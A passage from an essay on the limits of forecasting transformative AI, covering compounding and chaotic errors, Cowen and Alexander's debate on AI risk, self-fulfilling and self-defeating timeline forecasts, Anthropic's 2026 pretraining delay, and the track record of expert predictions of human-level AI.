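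If the four errors are independent, they will partly cancel. Multiplying numbers means adding their logarithms, and the typical size of a sum of independent errors grows with the square root of their number. After four links, the typical error is therefore a factor of 2 to the power √4, or 4, which gives the economist a range of 12,500 to 200,000 jobs. If all four errors run in the same direction, the factor is 2 to the power 4, or 16, and the range is about 3,000 to 800,000 jobs. With nine links, the two factors would be 8 and 512.

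The errors in an AI forecast tend to be in the same direction. An economist who underestimates next year's models will probably also underestimate the tasks they can do, the number of employers who want them and the time they save.

A 2025 note on vale.rocks argues against AGI timelines on the grounds that errors compound. Its author thinks that a range can be somewhat reasonable, a specific figure less so, and an accurate prediction of AGI's consequences less likely still. That ordering seems right, and someone who knows roughly how uncertain each link in the chain is can calculate how wide the range should be. Even with a range as wide as 12,500 to 200,000 job losses, a government planning to retrain clerical workers would know to expect neither a few hundred nor several million.

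### Small differences grow

In some systems, errors grow simply because time passes. Lorenz noticed this in 1961, when he restarted a computer simulation of the weather using a printout that had rounded 0.506127 to 0.506. The new run followed the old one for a while and then diverged completely.

In a chaotic system like this, a small error grows exponentially at some rate λ. A forecast stops being useful when the error reaches the largest size that its user can tolerate. The time this takes is the prediction horizon:

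T = (1/λ) ln(tolerance / initial error)

If errors double every two days, λ is about 0.35 per day. A forecast whose initial error is 1% of the tolerable error then lasts about 13 days. Measurements ten times better extend it to about 20 days, and another tenfold improvement to about 27. Each tenfold improvement adds the same span, ln(10)/λ, however good the data already were, so measurements a million times better would add only about 40 days. In the real atmosphere, errors in the smallest features grow fastest, so each successive improvement adds less time than the one before.

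Cowen's *The Epistemic Problem Does Not Refute Consequentialism* (2006), a philosophy paper about judging actions by results that nobody can foresee, describes how small differences might grow in human history. A driver who stops at a yellow light slightly delays other people, which changes the timing of later conceptions and so which children are born. Most of those children will have little effect on history, but Cowen argues that the world would probably have taken a very different path without Hitler, Lenin and Mao.

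This mechanism is slow. A child conceived tomorrow won't run a government or an AI company for decades, so it can't spoil a forecast for 2030. Other accidents can act much faster, such as a few hundred votes in a close election. Without a measured λ for society, we can't use the formula to tell whether the horizon is two years or fifty, and nobody has shown that errors about societies grow at a steady rate. The comparison with weather makes it plausible that detailed histories of the future are impossible, but how plausible depends on how detailed they are and how far ahead they go.

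### Outcomes missing from the list

With chaos and compounding, forecasters know what could happen, but not which possibility will occur or how large it will be. Rosenberg's examples are more troubling because people hadn't thought of the outcomes at all.

In 1960, a forecaster might have assigned probabilities to lasers being used to cut metal, measure distances and shoot down missiles, and left 10% for "something else". That 10% would have included carrying telephone calls. The forecast might have been perfectly calibrated, but no telephone company could have used it. New evidence wouldn't automatically have fixed it either, because Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising probabilities, only moves probability between possibilities that someone has already listed.

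Rosenberg suggests calling this situation "ignorance" instead of "uncertainty", since decision-makers don't have even a slightly informative probability distribution. He describes new technologies as building blocks whose effects depend on what people later build with them. Twenty blocks can form 190 pairs and 1,140 sets of three, and there is no quick way to tell which few will matter. Sony made the Walkman from existing batteries, magnetic tape and earphones. Other combinations need a block that nobody has invented yet. Airlines save fuel by using computers to plan routes around high-altitude winds, but this also requires weather satellites, which came many years after the first computers.

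The economic historian Joel Mokyr, whose comments appear with Rosenberg's paper, compares technology to evolution, in which a trait that arose for one purpose can end up serving another. Biologists can say that a 300-pound insect wouldn't survive, but Mokyr doesn't think ruling things out counts as prediction. Ruling things out can still be very useful. An engineer who knows that a river can't rise more than ten metres can decide how high to build a wall without predicting any particular flood.

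### What stays predictable

The economist Luc Soete, who also commented on the paper, worried about how Rosenberg had chosen his evidence. Rosenberg admitted it was anecdotal, but said he had deliberately included many of the twentieth century's most important innovations. Soete asked whether historians take an interest in certain technologies because their effects were surprising. An improved pump that was still used only to pump water wouldn't attract much attention. He also thought some fields were more predictable than others. Researchers find new drugs largely by trial and error, whereas each generation of computer chips follows fairly directly from the last.

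Averages and totals can be predictable even when the details are not. Nobody can say whether it will rain in Chicago on 10 July 2030, but July there will almost certainly be warmer than January. Sunlight largely determines the seasonal average, while chaotic weather makes individual days warmer or cooler than that average. Climate scientists can likewise predict that more carbon dioxide will warm the planet, because they are estimating how the average temperature responds to a change in the energy balance.

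Adding estimates with independent errors reduces the relative error, whereas multiplying them increases it. If an economist's estimates for 100 firms of equal size are each wrong by about 50%, and the errors are independent, the total will be wrong by only about 5% (50% divided by √100). But if every estimate is 50% too low for the same reason, such as an unexpectedly good new model, the total will also be 50% too low.

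Economic growth seems to be a predictable aggregate. In a 2026 Cato Institute podcast, the economist John Cochrane says that long-run growth in the United States has stayed around 2% a year, sometimes rising to 3% or 3.5%, and that even the biggest technological changes haven't pushed it to 10% or 15%. Somebody who knew nothing about cars, aircraft or computers could have predicted twentieth-century growth fairly well by assuming it would continue at about its usual rate.

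But aggregates can also depart from their past trends. Mokyr notes that for thousands of years, technological progress always petered out and economies settled back into a steady state. Then the Industrial Revolution made continual progress normal. An economist in 1700 could have cited a much longer record of stability than Cochrane can. Transformative AI would by definition change the world on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. The stable growth rate is therefore some evidence that it won't come soon, but helps little in predicting what would happen if it did.

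Higher-order effects can also be smaller than the effects that caused them. If each round of responses adds half as much as the round before, the total is only twice the first-order effect (1 + ½ + ¼ and so on), and the first two rounds account for three quarters of it. If each round is 80% as large as the last, the total is five times the first-order effect, and at 90% it is ten times, so a small error in estimating strong feedback can double the estimated total. At 100% or more, the total grows without limit unless something outside the calculation stops it.

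Some responses damp the original change. Rosenberg notes that when iron steamships threatened wooden sailing ships, shipbuilders improved the wooden ships' hulls and added machinery that cut their crews by two thirds. This presumably delayed the sailing ships' replacement, though he allows that the timing may have been a coincidence. Someone who had assumed that everything else would stay the same would have predicted a faster change than the one that occurred. AI could produce both damping and amplifying responses. Clerical workers who lose their jobs may find others at lower wages, while AI that helps researchers build better AI would amplify its own effects.

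People can sometimes predict a second-order effect if they understand the incentives involved. In the 1690s the philosopher John Locke opposed a bill to lower England's maximum legal interest rate. According to Econlib's summary, he argued that lenders and borrowers would find ways around the law, that borrowers would bear the cost, and that there would be less credit where people obeyed it. He needed only a sound idea of what people do when the law forbids a price they are willing to pay, not a complete model of English society. But he was reasoning about a familiar kind of law, and there is less reason to trust similar reasoning about actors, institutions or products that don't exist yet.

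### When effects reach back to the date

Most of the consequences that people find hardest to predict would come after AGI, so they can't affect when it arrives. If AGI comes in 2032, its effects on religion or marriage in the 2040s make no difference to a forecast of the date. The only effects of AI that can change the date are those of earlier systems that change how quickly people build the next ones. Chatbots may change how children learn to write without changing the pace of AI research, unless parents object and persuade a legislature to restrict AI companies.

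Feedback on the arrival date is most likely to come through money, regulation, war or public reaction. Soete argues, for example, that when central banks raised interest rates to fight inflation in the 1980s, they also led companies to favour research that would pay off quickly. At the German chemical company Hoechst, independent strategic research fell from 75% of all research and development to 25%. A forecaster dating an invention that depended on strategic research would have needed to consider monetary policy.

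Mokyr describes how opponents of new textile machines burned down the workshops of Barthélemy Thimonnier, who invented a sewing machine in France, and John Kay, who invented the flying shuttle for weaving in England. Cochrane blames public fear for holding back nuclear power, and genetically modified food in Europe, for a generation. War can instead speed up a technology, as it did when the builders of the atomic bomb received almost unlimited money.

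Simple arithmetic shows which surprises would matter most for AI. Suppose, for illustration, that AGI needs 100 times as much effective computing power (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) as today's systems, and that the supply grows fourfold each year. AGI would then be about 3.3 years away.

| What turns out differently | Wait for AGI |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.3 years |
| Developers suddenly lose half their computing power, then growth resumes | 3.8 years |
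| Growth slows permanently from fourfold to twofold a year | 6.6 years |
| AGI needs 10,000 times as much effective computing, not 100 times | 6.6 years |

Developers whose computing power doubles every six months would make up the loss of half of it in six months. Even underestimating the computing power needed for transformative AI by a factor of 100 only doubles the wait. In weather forecasts, small errors grow exponentially into large ones, but here exponential growth in computing power turns large errors about the requirement into modest errors about the date. This holds only if that growth continues, so a forecaster can ignore thousands of AI's effects but has to be right about the few that would change investment, research or the law enough to alter the growth rate.

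The longer AGI takes to arrive, the more time these indirect effects have to act. Someone who expects it in two years has to consider what investors and governments will do in that time, whereas someone who expects it in 2045 has to allow for several new governments, perhaps a financial crisis, and public opinion shaped by AI products that nobody has designed yet. Other countries may also carry on when one slows down. Cochrane thinks the United States could slow AI at home but not in China. If so, even a drastic American law might delay AGI worldwide by less than its supporters and opponents expect.

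Unpredictable consequences are a serious objection to a confident forecast for 2045, but a much weaker objection to a forecast for next year. They don't make the date when transformative AI arrives as hard to predict as the consequences themselves.

### Cowen's case for taking the plunge

Cowen wrote his 2023 essay mainly against people who think AI is likely to destroy humanity. He doesn't try to refute their arguments step by step, because he thinks doing so creates the illusion that anybody can predict such things. He wants society to "take the plunge" and develop AI, though he supports technical safety work and has funded some.

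Cowen's strongest reason concerns a bias in how people imagine the future. Destruction is easier than creation, and it is also easier to describe. Someone starting from a blank page can explain in a few steps how AI might kill everyone, but would struggle to explain how millions of people might adapt to it successfully. Cowen argues that the longer they think about it, the more pessimistic they will become.

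Cowen invokes the economist Friedrich Hayek but doesn't develop the connection. Hayek argued in 1945 that a society's knowledge is scattered among its members and that no planner could collect it. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and thousands of manufacturers use less of it or find substitutes without needing to know why it is scarce. An expert asked beforehand how society would cope could name only a few of these adjustments. Similarly, an expert imagining an AI disaster would leave out most of the ways people might prevent it. This is a better argument than "nobody knows, so don't worry" because it gives a reason to think that predictions of disaster are too pessimistic.

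Cowen's other main argument is that no safe alternative exists in which everything stays as it is. He thinks the world is leaving an unusually calm period with or without AI, and that American dominance is also under strain. If every option is radically uncertain, uncertainty alone doesn't justify rejecting the one that includes AI. In *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (2023), he added that people worried about AI need a more convincing case, and that they are too willing to give the state more power in response to a risk that is far from certain.

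### Alexander's reply

Scott Alexander replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, that "it'll be fine" does not follow from "we have no idea what will happen". He calls this inference the Safe Uncertainty Fallacy, and says people used to make the same mistake about AI timelines. He grants that the future of AI is very uncertain, and thinks it will probably be fine.

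Alexander struggled to find a strong version of Cowen's argument, so he tried three. In one, Cowen may mean that new things rarely kill everyone, and that a very uncertain argument can't overturn such a low base rate. Alexander replies that if a starship 100 miles long were approaching Earth, there would be no base rate for it, and nobody would conclude that it was harmless. Different comparisons also suggest different risks from AI. About a hundred major inventions haven't killed humanity, which suggests a very low risk. But Alexander says that each time our ancestors gave rise to a more intelligent species, the new one wiped out the old, which suggests a very high risk. This second comparison is shaky, because in most of these cases nobody knows whether the newer species caused the older one's disappearance. Alexander's main point, though, is that people still have to argue about which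 comparison to use.

The chance of extinction can be substantial even if each specific scenario is improbable. If there are 100 equally likely scenarios and humanity dies out in 30 of them, each has a probability of 1%, but the chance of extinction is 30%. This is a serious problem for Cowen's claim that all specific scenarios, including extinction, are improbable. Alexander points out that anyone could make the starship seem safer just by thinking of more harmless reasons for its visit.

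The third possible reading of Cowen is that people should treat anything unproven as having no chance of happening. Alexander compares this to early claims that there was "no evidence" the new coronavirus could spread between people. Nobody had studied whether it could at the time, and it did spread that way. But this is probably the least fair of the three readings, because Cowen calls the danger from AI distant, not impossible.

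Alexander puts the chance that AI will cause human extinction at 33% and asks Cowen for a number. Cowen doesn't give one in his essay, and it is hard to see what evidence would persuade him that a particular AI system was too dangerous. His agnosticism is also selective, since he expects AI's benefits to considerably outweigh its harms, which is itself a prediction about the long-term consequences of a radical technology. The Hayekian argument also has a gap, because manufacturers survive a tin shortage and can adapt to higher prices, whereas people might not survive their first mistake with a sufficiently dangerous AI.

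Alexander doesn't answer the Hayekian argument, since none of his three readings addresses the possibility that people systematically overlook future defences. His only answer to Cowen's claim that standing still isn't an option is a joke about how good American society is at strangling innovation. He doesn't derive his 33% in the essay, and his advice to assign 50% in cases of complete ignorance relies on the principle of indifference, as does the counting he objects to.

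### What ignorance recommends

Cowen's 2006 paper provides an argument against his later essay. He imagined a suicide bomber about to set off a nuclear weapon in Manhattan. Stopping the bomber would change which people are born afterwards, and one of them might be another Hitler, but nobody would let the bomb go off for that reason. A large enough immediate harm outweighs ignorance about the distant future, and human extinction would be a much larger harm than the destruction of Manhattan. Cowen could reply that everyone knows what a nuclear bomb will do, while nobody can estimate the chance that AI causes extinction. This is a fair reply, but it makes the disagreement about the evidence for a particular danger, as Alexander wanted.

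By July 2026 Cowen had endorsed a more active response. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) announced a statement by economists and AI researchers warning that AI might transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. The statement called for guardrails and institutions to steer the technology. Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) lists Cowen among the nearly 2,000 signatories, and Fortune (2026) interpreted the statement as an admission that economists are working without adequate information.

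Cochrane, speaking to the Cato Institute, objects that people who admit they don't know what AI will do are in no position to steer it. He would rather deal with problems as they appear, as happened with aircraft safety. But he is also confident that AI will create more jobs than it destroys, because earlier technologies did. His policy therefore also relies on a forecast that the familiar pattern will hold.

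DBx (2024), on the economics blog Cafe Hayek, uses Rosenberg's findings to warn against industrial policy, in which governments choose technologies to support. Rosenberg himself concluded only that governments should avoid committing early to a single large project, make decisions in stages and fund research into many alternatives, so that they could change direction as they learned more. His main example was American energy policy, which had concentrated on nuclear power and neglected other sources. Deciding in stages works well when people can recover from mistakes and notice them in time. In Cochrane's example, aircraft crashed, investigators found out why, and engineers built safer ones. The people most afraid of AI doubt that they would get the same chance to learn.

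## Forecasts that change what they forecast

A published forecast of when AGI will arrive can change the date. Investors who read that AGI is three years away may put more money into AI companies and bring it closer, while a government that reads the same forecast may restrict those companies and delay it.

A forecast is self-fulfilling if publishing it makes it more likely to come true, and self-defeating if publishing it makes it less likely. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), a survey of research on predictions that influence their own outcomes, gives an example of each. A video site that predicts a visitor will like a video displays it prominently, so the visitor is more likely to watch it. A navigation service that predicts light traffic on a road sends drivers there, and the road fills up.

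Two papers published in 1954 showed that a forecast can influence events and still be right. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern had concluded that economic forecasting was impossible with the tools of economics and statistics alone, because he thought any forecast published with enough authority would change what people did and so invalidate itself. His reasoning would also apply to AI timelines, since the people who build and regulate AI read them.

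### Allowing for the reaction

Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, distinguished private predictions, which can't affect events, from public ones, which can. They asked whether a public prediction could come true even though people reacted to it. They studied prices, while Herbert Simon studied elections in which forecasts lead some voters to back the likely winner and others to back the underdog. All three concluded that a correct public prediction is possible if the outcome stays within some limits and people's response is continuous, meaning that a small change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump.

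Suppose that AGI would arrive in 2030 if forecasters announced 2032, and that each year they move the announcement earlier provokes enough regulation to delay arrival by six months. If x is the announced date, then:

arrival = 2030 + 0.5 × (2032 − x)

If forecasters announce that AGI will arrive in 2028, their forecast will provoke regulation that delays it until 2032, even if they understood the technology perfectly. If they announce 2032, they will provoke less regulation, and AGI will arrive in 2030. To find a forecast that comes true, they can set the arrival date equal to the announced date and solve, which gives about 2030.7.

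Such a date has to exist even if the response isn't a straight line. Suppose forecasters consider only dates from 2027 to 2035. If they announce 2027, AGI arrives in mid-2032, five and a half years later than they said. If they announce 2035, it arrives in mid-2028, six and a half years earlier. As the announced date moves from 2027 to 2035, the forecast goes gradually from too early to too late, so it must be exactly right at some date in between, which mathematicians call a fixed point.

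The same method works when the forecast is a probability. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) gives a formula for elections in which a confident forecast leads the favourite's supporters to stay home. Suppose a candidate would have a 90% chance of winning if nobody published a forecast. Under the formula, announcing 90% cuts the candidate's chance to about 64%. Announcing 78% cuts it to 78%, so the 78% forecast is correct.

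### Knowing that a correct forecast exists doesn't find it

To calculate 2030.7 in the AGI example, the forecasters had to know exactly how regulators would respond. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that forecasters also need to know how much people will believe the forecast. A correct forecast might therefore exist without anyone discovering it. But forecasters don't always need to know the response precisely. If regulators reacted half as strongly, the self-confirming date would move by only a few months, from 2030.7 to 2030.4.

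Forecasters could also try to reach the right date by revising their forecast. If they announce 2028 and work out from the reaction that AGI will now come in 2032, they can announce 2032 instead. Assuming regulators respond only to the latest forecast, the next revisions are 2030, 2031, 2030.5 and 2030.75, which converge on the correct date. But if announcing a date one year earlier delayed arrival by 18 months instead of six, there would still be a self-confirming date, 2031.2, but forecasters who started at 2031 would overshoot it by more each time, moving to 2031.5, 2030.75, 2031.9 and 2030.2.

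There can also be more than one correct forecast. Palacio-Vera calls people who do what they expect others to do "trackers", and uses bank runs as an example. If depositors expect a run, they withdraw their money and cause one, and if they don't, the bank survives. AI investors might behave the same way. A forecast of 2030 could attract the money needed to build AGI by 2030, whereas a forecast of 2045 could drive investors away and delay it until 2045. Either forecast would come true, but its success would be little evidence of how well the forecaster understood AI.

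Forecasts that influence events make it harder to judge forecasters by results, because people's responses can make a forecast based on a bad theory come true or one based on a good theory fail. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish between predicting accurately by learning how the world works and doing so by steering the world towards the prediction. The head of an AI company who says that AGI is two years away and then raises money to build it is doing some of both.

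### When every announcement is wrong

A government with a firm threshold can break the continuity condition. Suppose it pauses AI development if the announced date is before 2031, which delays AGI until 2034. If the announced date is 2031 or later, it does nothing, and AGI arrives in 2029.

| Announced date | Government's response | Arrival |
|---|---|---|
| 2029 | Pause | 2034 |
| 2030 | Pause | 2034 |
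| 2031 | No pause | 2029 |
| 2034 | No pause | 2029 |

Every announced date is wrong by at least two years, but a forecaster who predicted 2029 and told nobody would be right.

Publishing probabilities doesn't help if the government looks only at the average date. Suppose a forecaster says AGI will come in either 2029 or 2034. If they give 2034 less than a 40% chance, the average falls before 2031, the government pauses, and 2034 becomes certain. If they give it 40% or more, there is no pause and 2029 becomes certain.

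Real governments are less predictable, which makes the problem easier. Suppose the chance of a pause falls steadily from 100% when the average announced date is 2029 to zero when it is 2033. A forecaster can then give a 44% chance of AGI in 2034, after a pause, and a 56% chance of AGI in 2029, without one. The average is about 2031.2, which produces a 44% chance of a pause, as forecast. But anyone who remembered only the average would expect AGI around 2031, when the forecast gives it no chance of arriving.

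The forecaster can also choose the forecast at random. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that randomised forecasts can always be calibrated, even if people's responses change abruptly with the forecast. In the example, the forecaster could announce the last day of 2030 with a 40% chance and the first day of 2031 with a 60% chance. The average arrival date would then be 2031, matching the forecasts. But the forecasts would be almost useless, because they would always be roughly 2031 while AGI would arrive in 2029 or 2034. Perdomo shows more generally that forecasts calibrated in this way may explain none of the variation in outcomes. Matching on average also requires many repetitions, but AGI arrives only once.

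*On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) identifies a difficulty besides firm thresholds. A statistically correct public prediction may not exist even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless it uses a very narrow class of data. The 1954 result shows that Morgenstern was wrong to say public forecasts must fail, but it doesn't guarantee that an AI timeline can succeed.

### Moore's law as a target

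Moore's 1965 extrapolation of progress in computer chips is the best-known technology forecast that helped to fulfil itself. Sarma and colleagues describe how the Semiconductor Industry Association later used it as the baseline for its technology roadmaps, which helped companies, investors and governments coordinate research and investment. By 1996 Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because companies knew they would fall behind their competitors if they didn't keep up with it.

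A shared target is especially useful when companies depend on each other. A firm that makes chip-manufacturing equipment has to begin designing it years before anyone can use it, and takes less risk if its customers are planning for the same date. But setting a target doesn't make it achievable. If Moore had predicted a tenfold increase every year, the industry would presumably have missed it and stopped using it as a target. And the association's roadmap dates from the 1990s, so it can't explain why Moore's first ten-year forecast had come so close by 1975.

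AI forecasts could have a similar effect by influencing funding and recruitment. Sarma and colleagues argue that optimistic forecasts attract funding and talent, while pessimistic ones may reduce investment or make people complacent. But they note that optimistic forecasts also make regulation seem more urgent. Predicting an early date could therefore speed up AGI or delay it, and it isn't clear which effect is larger. They add that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, so their errors may be correlated. If everyone in such a group expects AGI in 2030, their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, though it may still help attract funding.

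Money can also influence the forecasts. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) argues that changes in AGI timelines often reflect funding cycles and competition between companies, and that promoters keep postponing the predicted date to sustain investment without having to answer for short-term results. The incentive is real, but one of the paper's own examples fits the argument badly. In 2011, Legg gave AGI a 50% chance by 2028. In December 2025, after enormous changes in AI funding, he still gave 50% by 2028, at least for his "minimal AGI".

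### Anthropic's delay

In autumn 2026 Anthropic, a leading AI company, slowed down partly because AI seemed to be advancing too quickly. In the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, its head, Amodei (2026), gave the drastic speed of AI's progress since the summer as one reason to slow the improvement of AI models. On 30 November he announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns general patterns from a huge amount of data. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from advancing its models to safety-related projects.

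The delay was mainly meant to improve the model's alignment and the security protecting its weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Amodei said that no safety incident had caused the delay. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In the discussion of StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, one reader asked whether Anthropic might just have finished pretraining some models and be moving on to the next stage of work as usual. Another replied that the staff transfers and security work also took substantial resources.

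The delay is only partly an example of a self-defeating forecast, because Amodei was reacting to past progress as well as to what he expected next. It still shows that a company's beliefs about the pace of AI can change that pace, though perhaps not by much. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that in the AI Futures Project's model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which he thinks is a slight underestimate. The effect is so small because Anthropic postponed a training run but continued its research.

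Amodei also proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to develop further models, and committed Anthropic to trying a 14-day wait. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates how long such a wait would delay artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI far beyond human ability.

| Measure | Milestone | Modelled delay | Estimated by |
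|---|---|---|---|
| One pretraining run starts six weeks late | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60–90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
| 60–90-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months | Lifland |
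| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |

A waiting period applies to each new model, so the total delay can be longer than a single wait. But it remains modest because researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Gould and Bostock conclude that the proposed waits would not gain the "extra year or two" that Amodei had hoped pacing would provide. Their agreement with Lifland isn't independent confirmation, because both analyses used the AI Futures Project's model.

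Delays of days or months make little difference to timelines whose 80% intervals cover decades. If companies never do more than this, forecasters can almost ignore the reaction to their forecasts, but they couldn't ignore a large intervention. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July that the AI Futures Project itself had proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040. If governments adopted that proposal because they believed the group's early dates, those dates would be wrong by more than ten years, a result the group would welcome.

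### Forecasting a world in which nobody slows down

The AI Futures Project's solution is to change the question its forecasts answer, by assuming that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) announced this change in August 2026, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, and admitted that they hadn't previously been clear about what they were assuming. Their supplementary materials had implied that the forecasts allowed for slowdowns such as government intervention, but some of the forecasters had been explicitly assuming that there would be none. The group's earlier medians are therefore harder to interpret than they looked, because its members may have been answering different questions.

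Assuming no slowdown makes the question much easier to model, because forecasters can estimate how computing power, algorithms and automated research affect progress without also predicting elections, laws and treaties. It also removes the circularity caused by regulation, since a forecast of what would happen without a slowdown isn't wrong if it leads to one. And a government deciding whether to intervene needs to know what would happen if it didn't. *Save 2050* (2026), which proposes a worldwide prediction platform, recommends phrasing forecasts as "if no action is taken" because people who see a bad outcome as inevitable may give up trying to prevent it.

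A forecast that assumes full speed doesn't predict when AGI will actually arrive. Suppose there are 100 equally likely futures. In 50 of them, AGI is technically feasible by the end of 2028, but companies or governments slow down in 40 of those 50. In the other 50, nobody slows down and the technology takes longer anyway. The full-speed forecast is therefore 50%, while the chance that AGI actually arrives by the end of 2028 is 10%. Both numbers are correct, but someone choosing a career or a pension needs the 10%. To get it, they have to estimate the chance of a slowdown, which is the political question that the forecasters set aside.

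It would also be a mistake to test the 50% forecast using only the futures without a slowdown. Slowdowns happened mainly in the futures where AI was advancing fastest, so the rest are an unrepresentative sample. AGI arrives by the end of 2028 in 10 of those 60 futures, or 17%, even though the forecast wasn't too high.

A forecast that assumes AI development proceeds at full speed can still affect when AGI arrives. How fast development can go depends partly on how many chips companies can afford, and an exciting forecast may help them raise the money. The assumption is also never exactly true, since even Anthropic's six-week delay violates it. A delay that postpones AGI by two or three days hardly matters, but if the predicted date passed without AGI, the forecaster could blame any number of small slowdowns unless they had said beforehand which ones would count.

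The group's next update used a looser condition. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would probably arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". Roughly, they mean AI that a company would choose over the world's best human researchers if it could have only one of the two. They did not define "substantial", and in the same post they called for an industry-wide pause, or at least a much slower pace. Three days later, in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, Jurkovic (2026) suggested a median of early 2028 for superintelligence without any slowdown, and urged people working on AI safety to seek a pause or aggressive pacing within 6 to 12 months.

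People can predict something and try to stop it without contradicting themselves. But if these forecasters got their pause in early 2027, nobody would find out whether the superhuman researcher would have arrived that year. People who want a slowdown also have a reason to give early dates, and a successful slowdown would protect them from being proved wrong. The best available check is to compare their models with measured progress before any pause. Lifland and colleagues reported one such comparison that was unfavorable to their own model. Even the most aggressive version of their August model had given less than a 4% chance to the speed-up from AI that they inferred in November.

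## Predictions and surveys of experts

AI researchers have predicted when human-level AI would arrive since at least the 1960s, and some of the dates they gave have passed. The AI researcher Herbert Simon wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be capable of doing "any work a man can do". Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of MIT's AI laboratory, predicted in 1967 that researchers would substantially solve the problem of creating artificial intelligence within a generation. I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked on wartime codebreaking with Alan Turing, wrote in 1965 about an "ultraintelligent machine" that would far surpass anyone at every intellectual activity. He thought it more probable than not that people would build one before the end of the twentieth century.

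Simon was clearly wrong, since machines in 1985 could do very little of the work people did. Minsky's "generation" is vaguer, but on any ordinary reading it ended in the 1990s. Good's prediction is the hardest to fault, because "more probable than not" could mean 51%, and someone who gives 51% should expect to be wrong almost half the time.

The roboticist Hans Moravec based his forecast on the trend in computer hardware. In *Mind Children* (1988) he estimated that matching the human brain would take about ten trillion operations per second. He expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach that speed before 2010, and a $1,000 personal computer to reach it by 2030. Both happened early. In 2003 Virginia Tech built a machine of roughly that speed from ordinary Apple desktop computers for about $5 million, and by 2017 a graphics card that fast sold for $700. Moravec had predicted the hardware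 well, but that speed was not enough to bring either machine close to human intelligence.

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, say that people are fairly good at predicting "grind", progress that comes from a lot of money and work, but bad at predicting "insight", which requires a new idea. Their example of an insight that nobody could date is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. They complain that many forecasters argue from faster computers to human-level AI without showing that no further insight is needed.

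### Ninety-five predictions

Four famous predictions can't show much about experts in general, because people remember the embarrassing ones. Armstrong and Sotala tried to do better with a database that Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter had compiled at the Singularity Institute, a research group concerned with advanced AI, by searching the literature since 1950. It contained 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave some kind of date for human-level AI.

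To compare predictions about AI, Armstrong reduced each one to a single year. If a predictor gave a year with 50% probability, Armstrong used that year. He took the midpoint of a range and the median of a group of experts. If someone gave a date only for superintelligence or a partial form of AI, he used that date unchanged. This method discarded the uncertainty in the predictions, so he treated "between 2020 and 2060" the same as "2040".

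Armstrong and Sotala then tested two popular theories. According to the first, predictors expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the predictor's life expectancy for 55 of the predictions, and only 12 of those (22%) put AI within five years of the expected death. According to the second, predictors always put AI about twenty years away, near enough to make their work seem important but far enough off that they will have retired before anyone can prove them wrong. This theory fit the data better, with 34 of the 95 predictions (36%) falling between 16 and 25 years ahead.

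That cluster is noticeable, but almost two thirds of the predictions fell outside it. Always saying "twenty years" is also not necessarily a mistake. Suppose AI is missing an insight that has about a 3.4% chance of being found in any given year, however long people have already been looking. The chance of finding it within twenty years is then 50%, so a sensible forecaster would have said "twenty years" in 1965, 1985 and 2005. There would be a one in eight chance of all three being too early. But this defence doesn't fit most of the predictors, because they claimed to know something about how AI was progressing, and people who are learning about a project's progress ought to change their estimates of the time remaining.

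A database of published predictions also overrepresents people who were excited enough to publish one. In 1972 the British AI researcher Donald Michie surveyed 67 computer scientists, and most of them put human-level AI about fifty years away or more. They were more cautious than Simon or Minsky. The database seems to count all 67 answers as one prediction.

### The experts who weren't

Armstrong and Sotala's most quoted finding was that experts' predictions closely resembled those of non-experts. They compared 62 predictions by experts with 33 by non-experts, and about the same share of each, 34% and 39%, put AI's arrival 16 to 25 years away. They concluded that there was no sign that expertise improved the predictions.

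The comparison rested on a spreadsheet error. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* (2016) points out that the public data have no column for whether a predictor was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column for how each person arrived at the prediction, which included the option "expert authority". That label applied to 62 predictions, made by experts who gave no reasons beyond their own intuition and by non-experts who relied on expert opinion. Experts who gave an argument went into the other group. Good, Moravec and the futurist Ray Kurzweil were each in both groups, which helps explain why the groups looked alike. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had made a mistake.

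Armstrong later divided an edited version of the data by the predictors' occupations.

| Predictor | Expected human-level AI in 10 to 25 years | Expected it in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

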